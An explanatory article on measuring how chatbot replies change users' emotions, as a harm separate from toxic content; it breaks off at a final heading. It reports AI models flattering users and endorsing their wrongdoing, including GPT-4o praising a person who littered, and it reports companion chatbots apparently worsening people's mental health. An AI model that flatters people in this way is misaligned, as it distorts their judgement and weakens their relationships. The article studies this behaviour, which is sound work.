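# Measuring how AI outputs affect users' emotions, as a harm separate from toxic content

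## How AI outputs are tested now, and what those tests leave out

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chatbots on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. A chatbot's output is whatever it writes back to a user. Developers test outputs for safety before they release a model. Most of this testing examines the content of the text, such as whether it insults someone or explains how to make a weapon. Little of it examines how the text affects the reader, who may feel calmer or much angrier after reading an entirely polite reply.

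The *emotional effect* of an output is the difference between a user's emotional state after it and the state that user would have been in after a different output or none. Whether such an effect is a harm in its own right is a separate question. It could also lead to harm indirectly, if the user's emotional state changes a later choice and that choice turns out badly. Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot about a refund, gets a curt refusal and grows angry. An hour later the customer, still angry, puts savings into a volatile stock, which falls. In other cases, the refusal may leave the customer unmoved, the anger may fade within minutes, or it may last but have no bearing on the investment. The stock may also rise, because a risky choice is one with a more variable outcome, which is not always a loss.

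### From text to a toxicity score

Text is considered toxic if human raters or a program judge it to be insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene. For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring toxicity has been Perspective API, a free service opened in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Researchers send it text and get back a score between 0 and 1.

The number comes from a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Jigsaw trained it on online comments that people had labelled, so that it could predict the labels from the words. Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, described the score as a measure of how closely a text resembles comments that people have called toxic or likely to make them leave a conversation. The service also gives separate scores for attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. The researcher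 picks a cut-off, such as 0.7, and counts any text that scores above it as toxic.

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive somebody out of the conversation. The second condition is a prediction about a reader, and nobody checks whether it comes true. The people who labelled the comments reported their own reaction or imagined someone else's, and they are not the people who later read similar text. The definition requires both conditions, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the labelling scheme let raters mark a comment as toxic on either one alone, so a comment can score high without any rater predicting that it would make someone leave.

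Leaving is a poor measure of anger, since an angry reader may well stay to argue. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, which suggests that the posts had kept some readers there longer. They conclude that the definition treats something that depends on the reader as a property of the text. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly drawn comment toxic, differences that a single score per text cannot represent.

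Toxicity classifiers also react to surface features. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reported an older test in which a sentence where a Black woman agrees with the previous comment scored 32%, while the same sentence from a French man scored 3%. Neither sentence seems likely to anger anyone. Classifiers can also miss text that does upset people, which matters more here. A courteous refusal, repeated word for word to someone with an urgent problem, contains nothing a toxicity classifier would flag.

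According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. One replacement, the open classifier Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it uses Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. Newer tools such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible because testers can write their own definition in a prompt, but they still take in text and return a judgement about that text.

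### From many scores to a failure rate

A safety benchmark applies such judgements to a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, then adds up the results. *AILuminate* (2025), the benchmark of the non-profit consortium MLCommons, includes prompt datasets, a "response evaluator" that grades the replies, and a reference system. If the grader marks 50 of 1,000 replies as violations, the failure rate is 5%.

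Developers publish similar figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic tested harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported a "harmless response rate", the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm requested. The rate was 94.67% for the model on its own and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, includes the same kind of measure. These tests measure dangerous help and Perspective measures rudeness, but both are *content evaluations*, which score a model's outputs without measuring anything about the user.

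A failure rate depends heavily on the grader. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and many of the replies it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. Results also changed unintentionally when Jigsaw retrained Perspective, its toxicity classifier, without assigning version numbers. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring another benchmark this way changed its ranking of 37 language models, as Hartmann and colleagues recount.

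Some content evaluations deal with emotional subjects. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced one set of tests on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and another on mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists emotional reliance as one of six categories of test for users under 18. The graders check whether a reply complies with OpenAI's policies and standards, not how it affects users, so a model's results don't show whether any of its users grew dependent on it.

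Anthropic also runs longer tests in which an older Claude model acts as a *simulated user*, playing a persona whose aims and tactics were written by policy experts. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases on its own (with a margin of error of 14 points) and in 94% on claude.ai (7 points). These tests can catch a model that starts well but gets worse as the conversation goes on. Like shorter tests, they don't show how a distressed person would feel afterwards, because no such person takes part.

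### Harms that arise in interaction

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that testing outputs one at a time misses harms that develop as a person interacts with a system. In their example, a student talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a safety test, but the student's decisions and emotional dependence shift in a worrying direction.

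Critics of current tests object that most are static, with one prompt, one reply and no history. Small effects can add up over many exchanges, and some behaviour, such as a model professing human-like desires, may appear only after several turns. They also object that the tests treat all users alike, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adjust their replies to the person they appear to be talking to. Their last objection concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects what the test's makers think it measures. A grader can establish that a reply contains manipulative language, but cannot tell from the text alone whether the reply changed anyone's decision.

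Developers have partly addressed the first two complaints. Anthropic simulates conversations of more than one turn, and OpenAI's standards for under-18s at least recognise that users differ. Neither practice addresses the complaint about validity, which bears most directly on anger. A single reply can annoy someone, whereas dependence may take months to develop. An experiment that shows people one reply and records how they feel would be static in Ibrahim and colleagues' terms, but it would measure readers' reactions more directly than a hundred-turn conversation between two models.

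Their paper makes an argument and doesn't estimate how many users suffer such harms. They still consider content evaluation sufficient for illegal or hateful text, where classifying the text completes the test. For harms that lie in the effect, they want measurements of psychological impact, including emotional states, and of what people do during and after the interaction. Those are the second and third links of the chain. The common kinds of study compare as follows.

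| Kind of study | What it observes | What it leaves to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier or safety benchmark | The output | Everything that happens to the reader |
| Conversation with a simulated user | The output, over several turns | Everything that would happen to a real user |
| Experiment in which people read or chat, then report their feelings | The output and the emotional state | Later choices and their consequences |
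| Laboratory study that makes people angry, then offers them a gamble | The emotional state and a later choice | Whether a chatbot would cause the same anger, and whether the choice matters outside the laboratory |
| Field study of accidents, losses or other records | Choices or consequences in ordinary life | Often the emotion, and usually what caused it |

No known study observes all four links in the same people, so any claim about the whole chain joins findings from different experiments.

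### Telling emotions apart

An emotion is a fairly brief state that combines a feeling, bodily changes and an urge to act. It is about something, as when a driver is angry at the car that cut in. A mood lasts longer, is usually weaker, and doesn't have to be about anything in particular. Psychologists often describe both on two scales, *valence* (unpleasant to pleasant) and *arousal* (calm to activated).

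A test that recorded only that users "felt worse" after a chat would not distinguish anger, irritation, sadness and fear. Anger is unpleasant and high in arousal. Irritation is a weaker form of anger with lower arousal, and sadness is unpleasant but usually low in arousal. Fear is almost the same as anger on both measures, though few people who felt either would confuse them. They differ in how the person sees the situation. An angry person blames someone or something, while a frightened person sees a threat and does not know how it will turn out. Failing to separate the two would matter a great deal if they push later choices in opposite directions, as one influential theory predicts.

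### What an experiment has to show

People often reach a support chatbot already annoyed, so anger after a chat is weak evidence that the chat caused it. Nobody can observe how the same person would have felt after a different reply. Experimenters instead compare groups using *random assignment*, in which chance decides who receives a curt reply and who receives a neutral one. The people who receive the neutral reply are the *control group*. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, including in how annoyed they are, so a later difference too large for chance to explain is due to the replies.

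Suppose 100 people get curt replies and 100 get neutral ones, and all of them rate their anger from 0 to 100. The averages are 34 and 28. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their group's average, is 20. The *effect size d* is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

d = (34 − 28) / 20 = 0.3

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that a random person from the curt group would report more anger than a random person from the control group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

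Repeating the experiment with another 200 people would give a somewhat different result, and a *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In this example, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58, so the data are about as consistent with a negligible effect as with a moderate one.

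Researchers can also mislead themselves by measuring many things and reporting only those that showed an effect. A study that records five emotions and four kinds of choice allows twenty comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass the standard 5% threshold for a "significant" result. The usual safeguard is *preregistration*, in which researchers record their hypothesis, sample size and analysis in a public registry before they collect data. Readers can then see which comparisons the researchers had planned to test.

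## Whether an emotional effect is a harm of its own

The case for testing emotional effects separately from content rests on four premises:

1. An output can change a user's emotions without being toxic, and a toxic output can leave them unchanged.
2. Some of these changes are bad for the user, either in themselves or because of what the user then does.
3. Scores based on content do not track the changes.
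4. Researchers can measure the changes separately.

If all four claims are true, a developer who tests only content is missing harms that another kind of test could find. Experiments can test the third and fourth, and the evidence on them comes later. The first two depend more on what counts as an effect or a harm. Someone could accept the first and still reject the second, arguing that a chatbot can annoy people without harming them.

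### Four replies

Premise 1 only says that toxicity and emotional effect can come apart, so one clear example in each direction establishes it.

Suppose a user proposes a game of insults and asks a chatbot to be merciless about their haircut. The chatbot writes that it looks like the work of a drunk gardener. Many raters would call that toxic out of context, but the user laughs. A polite paragraph about respecting people's appearance would probably have annoyed the user more, so the insult had a better emotional effect. But asking for insults doesn't make all of them harmless, and a joke about the user's weight might still hurt.

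In another conversation, a student asks for help with an essay and the chatbot replies that she is too stupid for university. She didn't ask for an insult, and it hurts her. Toxicity classifiers are built to find such replies. Premise 1 is compatible with rude chatbots upsetting people more often than polite ones, which experiments can check. How much the insult hurts still depends on the reader. A confident student might send a screenshot to her friends, while one who already fears failing might give up on the essay.

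*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hazards, harms and risks. A *hazard* is a potential source of an adverse outcome, such as bleach. The *harm* is the outcome itself, such as a chemical burn, and the *risk* combines the harm's likelihood and severity. The paper treats a language model's behaviour as a hazard, so in these terms a toxicity score measures a hazard. According to the paper, the risk depends on the application and the audience, and some outputs do damage only in a specific setting or after repeated use.

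The curt refusal of a refund contains no insult, but it makes the customer angry. Some of that anger comes from losing the money and would follow even a kind refusal. Suppose customers' anger, rated from 0 to 100, averages 60 after a curt refusal, 45 after a refusal that explains the rule and names someone to contact, and 10 after a refund. The curt refusal raises anger by 50 points compared with the refund and by 15 points compared with the better refusal. Both are emotional effects, but the 50 points mostly reflect the company's refund policy and the 15 points reflect the chatbot's wording. A tester has to choose the comparison before running the test, or the result will be hard to interpret.

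Politeness can also fail people who are already in distress. In *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that builds AI evaluations, describes a user who tells a mental health chatbot that they have been feeling hopeless. The chatbot says it is sorry and gives a crisis line number. According to the article, this reply passes a standard safety test, though a trained clinician would first ask what the person feels hopeless about and since when. The worry is that the stock reply leaves the person feeling dismissed. This clinical judgement is plausible, but the article includes no measurements of how people felt after reading such replies.

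Accurate bad news is harder to classify. Suppose a user pastes in a biopsy report and asks what it means, and the chatbot answers in one line that the cancer has spread. The reply is true and not toxic. It may terrify the user, but most of the terror comes from the fact itself, and no truthful answer would avoid it. The chatbot's wording is responsible only for the distress that a gentler reply with the same information would have avoided. Doctors treat delivering bad news gently as a skill. SPIKES, a widely taught protocol that Walter Baile and colleagues published in 2000, includes a step in which the doctor finds out how much the patient wants to know before giving the news.

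Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on AI-written health information, has seen this problem often enough to propose a test for it. *I want a benchmark for emotional upset* describes a model that advised a cancer patient who was not dying to "get their affairs in order." The advice was polite but misleading because it implied that death was near. In an older project, Reiter and colleagues worried that an upsetting text could trigger a heart attack in a reader.

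Simone Balloccu's doctoral work at Aberdeen is the closest thing to a prototype of Reiter's benchmark. Balloccu collected 2,400 statements from people about why they struggled to eat healthily, had ChatGPT 3.5 respond to each, and asked nutrition experts whether the responses were safe and appropriate. The experts judged 15% unsafe. In one case, a person taking medication for depression and anxiety wrote that the pills had caused weight gain they couldn't control. ChatGPT suggested keeping a journal of food and exercise. An expert called this dangerous because the weight gain did not depend on anything the person was doing.

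The 15% comes from experts' judgements of the text. Nobody asked the people who had written the statements how the replies made them feel, so the figure is not a rate of emotional upset. The model is also several generations old. Balloccu tried using a language model to pick out the unsafe replies, with poor results, so a working benchmark would need a better grader. Reiter accepts that no benchmark can measure real-world impact directly and hopes only that this one would help predict it. He failed to get funding to continue the work. Safety staff at AI companies told him they recognised the problem but had other priorities, which one attributed to governments' focus on criminals who misuse AI.

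Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't establish much on its own. Two of the four replies, the refund refusal and the biopsy answer, could produce equally strong emotions, yet most people would blame the chatbot much more for one than for the other.

### Hurt, offence and harm

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defines harm, in the sense that matters for criminal law, as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. Interests are the things in which a person has a stake, such as health, a livelihood or a friendship. Many unpleasant experiences don't set back any of these. A pang of disappointment or a minor ache is a *hurt*, and it becomes a harm only when it is bad enough to interfere with the person's interests.

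Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985) defines *offence* as an unpleasant state, such as disgust, embarrassment or annoyance, that is caused by someone else's wrongful conduct and that the sufferer resents. Feinberg asks readers to imagine a bus ride on which other passengers behave in increasingly revolting ways. Getting off would mean missing an important appointment. The ride is awful, but it leaves the reader's health, money and plans unchanged. Feinberg thought that governments are sometimes justified in restricting conduct that only offends people, but that offence is generally less serious than harm. Offence that is very intense or lasts long enough can become a harm.

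Feinberg also judged the seriousness of an offence by how strong and lasting the reaction is, how many people would share it, how easily they could have avoided the cause, and whether they agreed to it. The user in the insult game agreed, so the haircut joke barely counts as an offence. An infuriating reply is more serious when a customer can reach a company only through its chatbot, because the customer can't easily avoid it. Feinberg would have given less weight to reactions that come from unusual sensitivity. This is harder to defend for a chatbot, because its developer knows that people in distress will use it and can test for their reactions in advance.

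Feinberg's second condition, that a harm wrongs the person, also needs some adapting. Many people doubt that a chatbot can wrong anyone, but the company that releases it can wrong users, for instance by using it to handle complaints after tests have shown that it enrages people.

According to Premise 2, some emotional changes are "bad for the user", which is a weaker claim than that they are harms in Feinberg's sense. On a hedonist view, where only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, even ten minutes of irritation is slightly bad. But nearly every product irritates someone, so slight badness is a weak reason for a new kind of safety test. The premise is more convincing if the upset lasts or leads to something worse.

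### Passing upset, lasting distress and harmful consequences

The AI safety taxonomy in *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. The paper describes a system that predicts what would happen if a language model complied with a user's request. A model lists everyone the reply might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action, then labels each effect by likelihood, severity and immediacy. The taxonomy, which draws on the moral philosophers Bernard Gert and John Rawls, contains 15 types of harmful effect. Two are psychological: *transient emotional changes*, which include anger, frustration, fear and sadness, and *persistent emotional state changes*, which include chronic stress, trauma and depression.

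Severity is a separate label with four levels. A *minor* harm is isolated, temporary and reversible, while a *major* one is irreversible and may destroy a person's quality of life. The system combines the labels into a harmfulness score H:

H = Σ γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(extent) · W(immediacy)

The sum runs over every combination of person or group, action and effect. Each W is the weight for one label, and "extent" means severity. γ discounts effects that are beneficial or that come later. Because the weights are multiplied, an effect adds nothing to the score if any of its weights is zero.

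Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and the fitted model gave minor harms very little weight. A reply almost certain to irritate a million people for five minutes each would therefore add almost nothing to the score. This is weak evidence that such irritation doesn't matter, because the weights were fitted to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, and mild annoyance doesn't help distinguish them. Different labels would produce different weights, and users of the system can set the weights themselves.

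The effects in the taxonomy are also predictions. For a question about what set off the Rwandan genocide, the system predicts that an informative answer has a low likelihood of causing the user minor passing upset and a low likelihood of causing significant lasting change. The 126 people the researchers surveyed mostly agreed that such predictions were plausible, but the researchers did not record how anyone felt after reading the answers.

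The main reason to care about passing upset is scale. If a chatbot sends 100 million replies a day and one in a thousand irritates someone for ten minutes, the total is almost 17,000 hours of irritation daily. Utilitarians add up such amounts and may conclude the total is serious. T. M. Scanlon argues against this kind of adding in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones, a technician trapped in a television station, is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued however many people are watching. On that view, no amount of brief irritation adds up to one serious injury, though a developer who could prevent the irritation without any downside would still have a reason to do so.

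Lasting distress is much easier to call a harm, because someone who sleeps badly for months or stops seeing friends has suffered a clear setback. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes cases from mental health practitioners in which companion chatbots appear to have worsened people's mental health, with delusions, self-harm and suicide among the results. Case reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. These cases also involve attachment to a flattering companion over time, which is very different from a single reply that makes someone angry.

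A brief emotion can do lasting damage if it comes at the wrong moment. Someone who is furious for fifteen minutes can resign from a job or drive too fast. The feeling itself may be mild, so the harm depends on what the person decides while feeling it. This is the most important way anger can lead to harm, and the one that needs the most evidence, because the anger has to carry over into decisions unrelated to the chatbot.

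### What courts and regulators count

Courts have heard claims for emotional distress for more than a century and have been reluctant to award compensation when distress is the only harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, says that a person can recover damages if someone intentionally or recklessly causes them severe emotional distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. Its commentary excludes "mere insults, indignities, threats, annoyances, petty oppressions, or other trivialities". Claims over careless conduct face further barriers that vary by state. For example, many courts have required that the claimant was in physical danger or saw a close relative suffer an injury.

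English courts have required illness, not just distress. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a practical joker told a woman that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. The shock made her physically ill for weeks, and the court awarded her £100. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a claim of this kind requires physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness. It refused to block a pianist's memoir that might have distressed his young son, holding that the father was justified in telling his own story. That reasoning also fits accurate bad news, which causes real distress but which the speaker has a good reason to give.

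By these standards, almost no irritating chatbot reply would support a lawsuit. But courts set strict standards partly because distress is easy to fake and hard to prove, and because they don't want to hear a case about every rude remark. Someone comparing two versions of a chatbot doesn't have to decide whether one person owes another money, so a much lower standard would be enough. American law also makes an exception relevant to customer service. Under the *Restatement*, common carriers such as railways are liable for their staff's gross insults to passengers, and the standard for liability is lower than it is between strangers.

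Regulators have recently gone further than courts, and China's have gone furthest. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from an early focus on content controls to a wider range of harms, including psychological ones. Article 11 of the draft would have legally required providers to "assess users' emotions and their degree of dependency on the products and services", as translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*.

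The duty does not appear in the final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa published the full text in Japanese (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Article 13 requires providers to identify promptly the safety risks that users face. If a provider finds that a user is having extreme mood swings, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of self-harm or another threat to life, or faces a serious loss of property, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 23 requires providers' safety assessments to cover how well they recognise and handle users in extreme states. Article 8 bans verbal violence that damages users' dignity and mental health, as well as content for minors that might cause extreme mood swings.

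On the day the rules took effect, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that they require platforms to "detect emotional distress". This slightly overstates the requirement, since the duty to calm a user begins once the provider has noticed the mood swings. Still, a provider could hardly identify risks or pass the assessment without looking for them. The rules concern the user's emotional state, whatever caused it, so someone who arrives in despair after a bereavement triggers the duty, while someone whom the chatbot has mildly annoyed does not. The rules also exclude customer service, work assistants and other services without continuing emotional interaction, so they would not apply to the refund chatbot. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists ordinary fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000).

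Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list the laws' common themes as telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and banning chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Assessing users' emotions is not among them. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative techniques, but only those that change people's behaviour in ways that cause harm, so it would not cover a technique that only upset them. None of these rules requires a provider to measure how its replies change users' emotions. Lawmakers in China considered a similar requirement but left it out.

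### Anger that is warranted

Sometimes people ought to be angry. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the chatbot correctly answers that the landlord has broken the law. The tenant gets angrier, which may help, because an angry tenant is more likely to demand the money back. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it does the angry person no good. A test that counted every rise in anger as a fault would penalise chatbots for correctly telling people they have been wronged.

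The objection also applies to anger at the chatbot. If a company wrongly refuses a refund, the customer's anger is a sign that something has gone wrong, but the main harm is the lost money. The company could make customers feel better and improve its anger scores by training the chatbot to apologise charmingly while refusing the same valid claims, but the customers still wouldn't get the money they were owed.

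A well-chosen comparison removes much of this difficulty. If researchers randomly assign tenants to one of two replies, and both replies say that the landlord broke the law, then that fact warrants about the same anger in both groups, and any difference comes from the wording. But a plainer reply may make people angrier by helping them understand how badly the landlord behaved. Someone then has to judge whether the extra anger was warranted, which again means judging the content. So emotional measurement can't fully replace judgements about the text, and anyone who reports a rise in anger needs to say what the anger was about.

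### Protecting people from their own feelings

A second objection is that adults can look after their own feelings, and that a company or government that does it for them is being paternalistic. Countries differ on this. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares how the United States and China regulate artificial intimacy. According to the paper, American law leaves users to decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and to bear the consequences, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Chinese rules treat users in such relationships as vulnerable and try to protect them more broadly.

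Measures meant to protect users can also distress them. Geopolitechs describes a hypothetical 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years and has no other outlet. Under the Chinese draft, a parent who believed the teenager was addicted could have had the entire chat history deleted just by emailing the company. Losing it might well distress the teenager more than anything the chatbot had said.

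This objection is strong against some interventions but much weaker against measurement. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good, and a developer who learns that a reply makes people miserable hasn't overridden any choice. The developer can fix the wording or publish the result, and users who like blunt replies can still ask for them. However, a system that infers every user's mood from their private conversations is intrusive even if nobody acts on the results. The Chinese draft tied its duty to assess emotions to the protection of privacy. An experiment with volunteers who know that researchers are recording their feelings avoids this intrusion.

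### Pleasant feelings and flattery

The most damaging objection is that a test that rewards pleasant feelings will reward flattery. AI researchers use *sycophancy* to mean a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. There is good experimental evidence that people like sycophantic replies and that these replies affect their judgement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and others of its generation, 11,587 prompts in which people asked for personal advice or described something they had done or might do. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community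 had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one example, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Chatbots tell people what they want to hear, even when harmful*, someone couldn't find a bin in a park and tied a bag of rubbish to a tree. Most Reddit voters disapproved, but GPT-4o praised the person's "intention to clean up".

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect the reader. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum, then read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the community's verdict against them. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the other, some participants were told that a person had written the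 reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all the replies. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them.

Afterwards, participants rated several things on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower each average rating was after a sycophantic reply, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

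| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) |
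| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

People who got the sycophantic reply thought it was better, trusted its source more and were more willing to come back for advice. They were also surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had their own view of what happened. Neither a warm tone nor who people thought had written the reply made a significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that the endorsement caused these effects and a colder style wouldn't have prevented them.

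The main results are about intentions. The closest measure of behaviour was an unplanned analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After an AI reply that disapproved of them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. The study had no neutral group, because the researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the study can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. For the real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), says that the team focused on relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress, so the results may not carry over to more serious ones.

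Cheng and colleagues also don't report participants' moods. They found that people preferred the flattering replies, which presumably felt nicer to read. If so, a test that favoured the replies that left people happiest would have favoured the ones that made them less willing to mend a relationship. Some of the replies that the Collective Intelligence Project criticises raise the same worry. For example, a user says that they have washed their hands twenty times that day and can think of nothing else, then asks which soap cleans best. Many models recommend a soap, which gives the user what they asked for but strengthens the compulsion.

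Lawmakers have begun to treat flattery as a danger too. The final Chinese rules ban catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a New York law signed on 28 October 2026 restricts companion features, including flattery and simulated emotions, for users under 18.

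The objection rules out any test that treats good feelings as the goal. A test for harm is still defensible if it can also count a pleasant emotion as harmful when that emotion leads the user into a bad choice. It also needs to compare equally truthful replies, so that hiding bad news can't improve a model's score.

### A working definition

An output has a *harmful emotional effect* if it leaves the user in a different emotional state than another reply would have, and the difference sets back the user's interests. The other reply must be one that the model could have given, and at least as truthful, useful and safe for others. The difference can set back the user's interests directly, through severe or lasting distress, or indirectly, by leading the user to make a choice they would not otherwise have made. An emotion that the user knowingly asked for doesn't count unless it goes well beyond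 the request.

The comparison with an equally good reply excludes most of the fear that follows a cancer diagnosis, but includes any fear added by needless bluntness. It also excludes a user's anger when a chatbot refuses to help build a weapon, because complying would have been less safe for others. A choice counts as a setback if it was bad given what the user could have known at the time, so a rash investment still counts even if the price rises.

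Under this definition, ordinary irritation with a chatbot is usually not a harm, because it is neither severe nor lasting. It becomes one only if it changes people's later behavior for the worse.

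## How a change in a user's emotions can be measured

Researchers have to measure how much a reply changes what people feel before they can test whether it changes what people do later. The measurement depends on what they compare the reply with and how they record the emotion.

### The quantity to estimate

In an experiment with random assignment, the effect on anger is a simple subtraction:

effect = average anger after the tested output − average anger after the comparison

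One group may happen to start out angrier, especially in a small study. Researchers can correct for this by also asking about anger before the conversation:

adjusted effect = (A₁ − A₀) − b × (B₁ − B₀)

A₁ and A₀ are the average ratings afterwards in the tested and comparison groups, and B₁ and B₀ are the average ratings beforehand. The slope b is how much higher the later rating tends to be for each extra point on the earlier one. In the example of the curt and neutral replies, the averages afterwards were 34 and 28, a difference of 6 points. If the curt group had started 2 points angrier and b were 0.5, the adjusted effect would be 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5 points. The correction also makes the estimate more precise. If ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.7 (where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), a study needs only about half as many people to reach the same precision as without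 the correction.

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. In an invented example, people ask a chatbot how to appeal a parking fine, and their anger afterwards averages 30 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the comparison group gets | Their average anger | Effect of the tested chatbot | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | 36 | −6 | Is the new model less annoying than the old one? |
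| A neutral reply with the same information | 25 | +5 | Does the wording make people angry? |
| A search engine | 42 | −12 | Are people calmer than with the tool they would otherwise use? |
| No conversation | 15 | +15 | Are people angrier than if they had left the matter alone? |

All four effects are correct. The neutral reply is the comparison that best fits the working definition of a harmful emotional effect, which compares an output with one at least as truthful and useful. The 15-point rise over no conversation includes anger about the fine itself, which people who had no conversation had less reason to think about.

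*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly varied whether people could use voice, how engaging the voice's personality was and what kind of task they got each day. By the end, participants were less lonely on average but socialised less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can compare versions of the product but can't show that using ChatGPT caused either change.

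A neutral group also helps explain a difference between two other groups. *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 91 people chatted for seven minutes each with a friendly, a confrontational and a neutral bot. Comparisons with the neutral bot can show whether confrontation made people feel worse or friendliness made them feel better. *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compared a polite chatbot with a rude one without a neutral version, so the difference between them could come from either the politeness or the rudeness. The rude chatbot also argued with what people said, because Ludlage thought rudeness would otherwise be unconvincing. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of disagreement.

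### When the average hides the harm

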